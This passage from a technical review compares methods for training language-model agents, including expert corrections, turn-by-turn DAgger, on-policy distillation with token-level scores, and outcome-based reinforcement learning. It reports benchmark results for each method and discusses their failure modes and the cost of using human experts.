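| With corrections, training on the learner's turns too | 31.8% |
| With corrections, keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

When corrections replaced about a third of the cloned trajectories, the agent solved 20 more tasks, though the total number of trajectories stayed almost the same. In early experiments, mixing full demonstrations with corrections also worked better than using either alone, perhaps because full demonstrations show how to begin a task well.

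Training on the learner's own turns as well as the expert's removed nearly all the benefit, even though all of these attempts had succeeded. The learner's turns include the fruitless searching that the expert had to correct. With a 7-billion-parameter learner, however, including them made no difference.

The repetitive runs had also passed the tests. In 43 of them, the agent read files at least 20 times in a row, and in two it took the same action three times in a row. These 45 runs made up less than 4% of the sample, yet keeping them lowered the score by 3.6 points. Keeping such runs lowered the smaller learner's score on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of such problems, from 17% to 11%, below its starting score of 13.3%.

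Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late handovers, using 372 corrections and 372 cloned trajectories in each case. The learner solved 31.2% of tasks at the start, 31.0% after training on handovers in the first seven turns, and 32.6% after training on handovers from turn 16 on. They conclude that later handovers help more, but the evidence is weak because the two results differ by eight tasks and neither is much above the starting score.

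### DAgger for agents

Li and colleagues run DAgger with each turn as one action, so control can switch between the expert and the learner at every turn. They run five rounds of 512 attempts each. The expert acts with probability 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the other three.

The expert therefore always takes most of the turns. Even in the last round, the learner has only a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of taking all of any given five consecutive turns. It gets plenty of practice continuing after one or two of its own turns, but almost none after a long stretch of them. For this reason, DAgger's original theory lets the expert's share shrink toward zero.

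In a second version, the learner acts for up to 40 turns before the expert takes over for good, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. Unlike that method, it also uses the expert's answers during the learner's turns as training data. Li and colleagues call this version AggreVaTe-style, but it doesn't measure the cost of actions as AggreVaTe does.

Two small models were trained on 2,338 repair tasks, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the expert, and tested on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran on the researchers' system.

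| Training | 4-billion-parameter learner | 8-billion-parameter learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single handover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These scores are useful for comparing training methods on small models. They don't show what agents can do now.

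All the methods started from the same models and used the same tools, but their training data differed. Cloning used 684 successful trajectories, while DAgger drew on up to 2,560 attempts and kept any that ended in a valid submission. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks. The comparison between DAgger and distillation is the fairest, because both had the same number of rounds, attempts and training passes. DAgger led distillation by 18 tasks with the smaller learner and 17 with the larger one.

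Another test of the smaller learner compared the methods at equal numbers of training examples. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, DAgger reached 26%, while cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. Li and colleagues also measured how much the learner disagreed with the expert on the learner's own attempts. With cloning, disagreement fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. Distribution shift would produce this pattern, because a cloned learner can keep improving on the expert's states while getting worse on its own. The robot study *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* is still the cleaner test because it matched the number of labels exactly.

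DAgger for agents needs only the expert's text, so the expert can be a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available. But the expert has to write an answer at every turn, including turns where the learner acts.

### A score for every token

In on-policy distillation, the expert writes nothing. The learner makes an attempt, and the expert only calculates how probable it finds each token that the learner wrote. In the basic version, the score of token a in state s is

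$$\log \pi_e(a\mid s)-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where π_e is the expert and π_θ the learner. A positive score raises the token's probability, and a negative score lowers it.

Suppose the learner has edited a file and its next token can be either "submit" or "test". The learner gives "submit" a probability of 0.8 and "test" 0.2, while the expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the learner writes "submit", the score is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. If it writes "test", the score is log(0.9/0.2), or +1.50. The average over the learner's choices is 0.8 × (−2.08) + 0.2 × 1.50, or −1.36.

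The same number without the minus sign is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL, from the learner to the expert. It is zero only if their probabilities agree. "Reverse" means the average is over the learner's choices, whereas cloning averages over the expert's. A cloned learner must give some probability to everything the expert does, but a learner trained with reverse KL can settle on one good option. If expert drivers pass a tree on either side, for example, the learner can always pass it on the same side.

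*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows how such scores can locate a mistake. A small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The expert gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer was also wrong, but it got no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

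The article also reports large savings in computation. A model with 8 billion parameters had cloned solutions to 400,000 problems and scored 60% on the 2024 problems of AIME, the mathematics competition. Distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 training steps. The researchers extrapolate from the earlier trend that cloning would have needed about 2 million problems in total to reach 70%, though they didn't run that training. They estimate it would have taken 9 times as much computation as distillation, or about 30 times counting the generation of the expert's solutions.

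In a separate test, they trained a model with reinforcement learning and then used it as the expert for a fresh copy of the model it had started from. The copy matched the expert with 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning had taken. The expert had to be trained first, so the saving applies only where a suitable expert already exists. The experiments also used mathematics problems, where no website or program responds to the learner's actions.

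### When the scores mislead

A stronger expert doesn't always produce a better learner. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using two different experts. The first was the same model after reinforcement learning, and the learner closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second was a related model with 7 billion parameters that was slightly better at math than the first expert, but the learner didn't improve. When the first expert was itself trained on the larger model's scores of its attempts, it fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning.

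Li, Zuo and colleagues trace the difference to how similarly the two models write. In successful runs, the share of likely next tokens shared by learner and expert rose from 72% to over 91%, while in the failed run it barely changed. One remedy was to clone first, by fine-tuning a learner on 200,000 of the expert's answers before distillation. This gave better results throughout training than distillation alone.

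The expert's scores also become less useful late in a long attempt. The same researchers took attempts of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the expert finish them. The expert's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the learner's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Part of this decline may have occurred because there was little left to change, not because the expert was confused. But if an expert can hardly improve the result by finishing an attempt itself, its scores for the next few tokens are unlikely to improve it either. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With longer limits, it became unstable, starting at the ends of the answers.

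Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found that the expert's scores can encourage a learner to keep repeating itself. Once the learner is stuck in a loop, the next repetition is easy to predict, so the expert also gives it a high probability. Each token then scores well even though the attempt is making no progress. Lauffer and colleagues had to filter the same kind of behavior out of successful runs.

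Some failures occur because the learner and the expert may split the same text into different tokens, which can give a harmless token a very low score. When Fu and colleagues ignored the affected special tokens, the learner's average on five mathematics tests rose from 36.4 to 40.7. Their main remedy compares the two models' probabilities for several of the expert's most likely tokens instead of one sampled token, and it reached 41.7. On household tasks in a text game, even the basic method raised the learner's success rate from 21.9% to 90.6%, using an expert that had specialized in the game and solved 95.3% of the tasks.

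When an agent takes many turns, the expert's scores may also become less reliable late in an attempt. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the expert assigned lower and lower probability to the learner's text in later turns, and that 200 training steps hardly changed this. The paper infers that the expert's scores become unreliable in unfamiliar states. *ATOD* (2026), however, found larger gaps between learner and expert in early turns than in late ones, and warns that late in an attempt both models' predictions depend on a history that may be full of the learner's errors. Neither measurement establishes how reliable the scores are, since the models could differ because only the expert is right, or agree because both are wrong.

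*State-OPD* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It kept the state of the environment but deleted the learner's earlier reasoning from the history. The expert then finished the task more often, and the benefit was larger at later turns. So part of the problem is that the learner's text misleads the expert, much as planted mistakes misled the models in the running-sum experiment.

Li, Zheng and colleagues address this by sharing control, as DAgger does. The expert takes every turn at the start of training, its share falls to zero over the first 80% of the steps, and the learner then works alone. The learner clones the expert's turns and receives scores for its own. Average success on three text-based tests was 25.5% higher in relative terms than with ordinary distillation, and the smallest learner gained the most. *UOPD* (2026) is more selective about when the expert helps. It uses the expert's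 uncertainty about each action the learner proposes, much as a robot-gated method determines when to call a person.

### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert, and the agent isn't limited to what an expert would do. An agent that repeats itself in a loop earns a reward only if the attempt still succeeds. But the agent gets very little information from each attempt. If it makes one fatal mistake at turn 12 of 40, the failure counts against all 40 turns, and the agent needs many more attempts to learn that the other 39 were fine.

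A weak learner may get no information from its own attempts. GRPO, the method in Li and colleagues' comparison, makes several attempts at each task and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If the learner has a 10% chance of solving a task, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time, and it learns nothing from that group because no attempt beats the average. This, along with the small number of tasks, may help explain why reinforcement learning added so little in that comparison. The learner can still learn from expert answers when all its own attempts fail.

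Outcomes can also be hard to judge. As Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, desktop programs rarely report whether the user's task is complete. They let a model judge the final screenshot and correct for its known error rates. If the judge accepts a share f of failures and rejects a share m of successes, the reward for a judgment r of 0 or 1 is

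$$\frac{r-f}{1-f-m}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of failed attempts (f = 0.1) and rejects 20% of successful ones (m = 0.2). An accepted attempt then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so real successes average 1 and real failures average 0. On three desktop tests, using these rewards raised the success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points, 5.1 points more than using the raw judgments.

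The learner's failures can also determine what it practices. In *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one model looks for patterns in an agent's failed attempts and another writes new tasks that test the same weaknesses. Reinforcement learning with these tasks raised the agent's success rate in simulated customer service from 66.4% to 74.9%, more than training on general tasks did.

### How much to clone first

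Most of these methods start from a cloned model, and researchers disagree about how much cloning should come first. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, trained a computer-use agent in four stages:

1. The agent clones only about 1,000 trajectories, chosen for variety.
2. It attempts tens of thousands of generated tasks and trains on its successes, after a judge has removed unnecessary steps.
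3. The researchers compare failed attempts with successful ones to find the first wrong step. The agent learns to prefer the right action there and, in the state just after the mistake, to prefer stopping to reflect over carrying on.
4. The second and third stages repeat.

A model with 32 billion parameters improved from 41.0% to 56.7% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. OpenCUA-72B, which had cloned human recordings, scored 45.0%. Redefining the available actions added 4.8 percentage points to the smaller model's score, the initial cloning added 2.6, training on its successes 3.1, learning from its failures 3.2, and repeating the training 1.9.

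Xue and colleagues report that heavy initial cloning often looked good on supervised measures but produced a model that was harder to improve later. They base this on more than a thousand experiments but give no figures for this comparison. The claim fits Wagenmaker and colleagues' finding that a clone can lose actions it needs for later practice. It seems to conflict with Li, Zuo and colleagues' finding that cloning 200,000 answers first helped, but they were doing distillation, which aims to make the learner like the expert, so starting closer to the expert helps. The learner in EvoCUA has to find solutions by trial and error, so it must still be able to try a range of actions after cloning.

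Results also conflict on whether to train the learner on its own successes. Doing so helped EvoCUA but badly hurt Lauffer and colleagues' larger learner. Thinking Machines Lab also found that fine-tuning a model on samples of its own answers made it worse at following instructions. Its explanation is that each small batch differs slightly from the model's usual behavior, so every update changes the model a little, and the samples soon stop matching how the model behaves. EvoCUA removed unnecessary steps from successful runs, and Xue and colleagues say that without this cleaning, their agent could end up clicking the same spot forever. Lauffer and colleagues removed only whole runs with obvious repetition. This difference in cleaning may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested this by changing only the cleaning.

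### When the expert is a person

People can't say how probable they find each token, so a person can't act as the expert in on-policy distillation. One could first clone the person's behavior and use the clone to score the learner, but the scores would reflect the clone's own mistakes. A person can still act as the expert in the other methods, which require different amounts of effort.

| Method | What the person does | Main cost |
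|---|---|---|
| DAgger at every turn | Writes the right action in every state | A very large number of answers, with new ones in each round |
| Expert corrections | Takes over once and finishes the task | Reading the agent's history and doing the remaining work |
| Takeover when needed | Steps in when something goes wrong | Constant watching, or frequent interruptions |
| Reinforcement learning | Judges finished attempts | Many attempts, with little information from each |

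If an attempt takes 30 turns and a person needs one minute for each answer, Li and colleagues' 2,560 attempts would require 76,800 answers, or 1,280 hours. Expert corrections would take less time. Collecting 961 successful handovers would take about 1,500 attempts at the 62.3% success rate of Lauffer and colleagues' main set, or 750 hours at half an hour per attempt. The people who recorded AgentNet completed about 15 times as many tasks, so a project of this size is realistic.

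In computer work, unlike in driving, a program can save the state of the computer and safely wait hours for a person to answer. But a person's clicks and commands lack the written reasoning that a model produces at each turn, so someone has to write it or a model has to add it afterwards, as in OpenCUA.

Shorter feedback could save the expert time. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trains agents on written critiques of their mistakes, together with corrections that state what they should have done instead. A person could write both without repairing the damage or finishing the task. Other methods add comparisons to existing recordings of the expert. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) samples the learner's own action in each recorded state and trains it to prefer the expert's action. *State2State* (2026) describes Early Experience, a method in which a program tries several alternatives to each recorded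 action and a language model explains why the expert's choice was better. Neither method requires more of the expert's time, but the learner still starts every comparison in a state the expert reached, so it doesn't see the results of a long series of its own mistakes.

Nearly all the evidence on correcting language-model agents comes from models acting as experts. Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts only as a possible extension. People might be better than these models at recognizing that an agent has misunderstood the task, and by Sriraman and colleagues' theorem, an expert's occasional mistakes matter less when the expert answers in states the learner has reached. But people may struggle to pick up someone else's half-finished work. In Laskey and colleagues' robot study, corrections from people on video led to worse results than extra demonstrations. A fair test for language-model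 agents would give the same engineers equal time for ordinary demonstrations and for takeovers, including the time spent reading the agent's history, and train one learner on each set.
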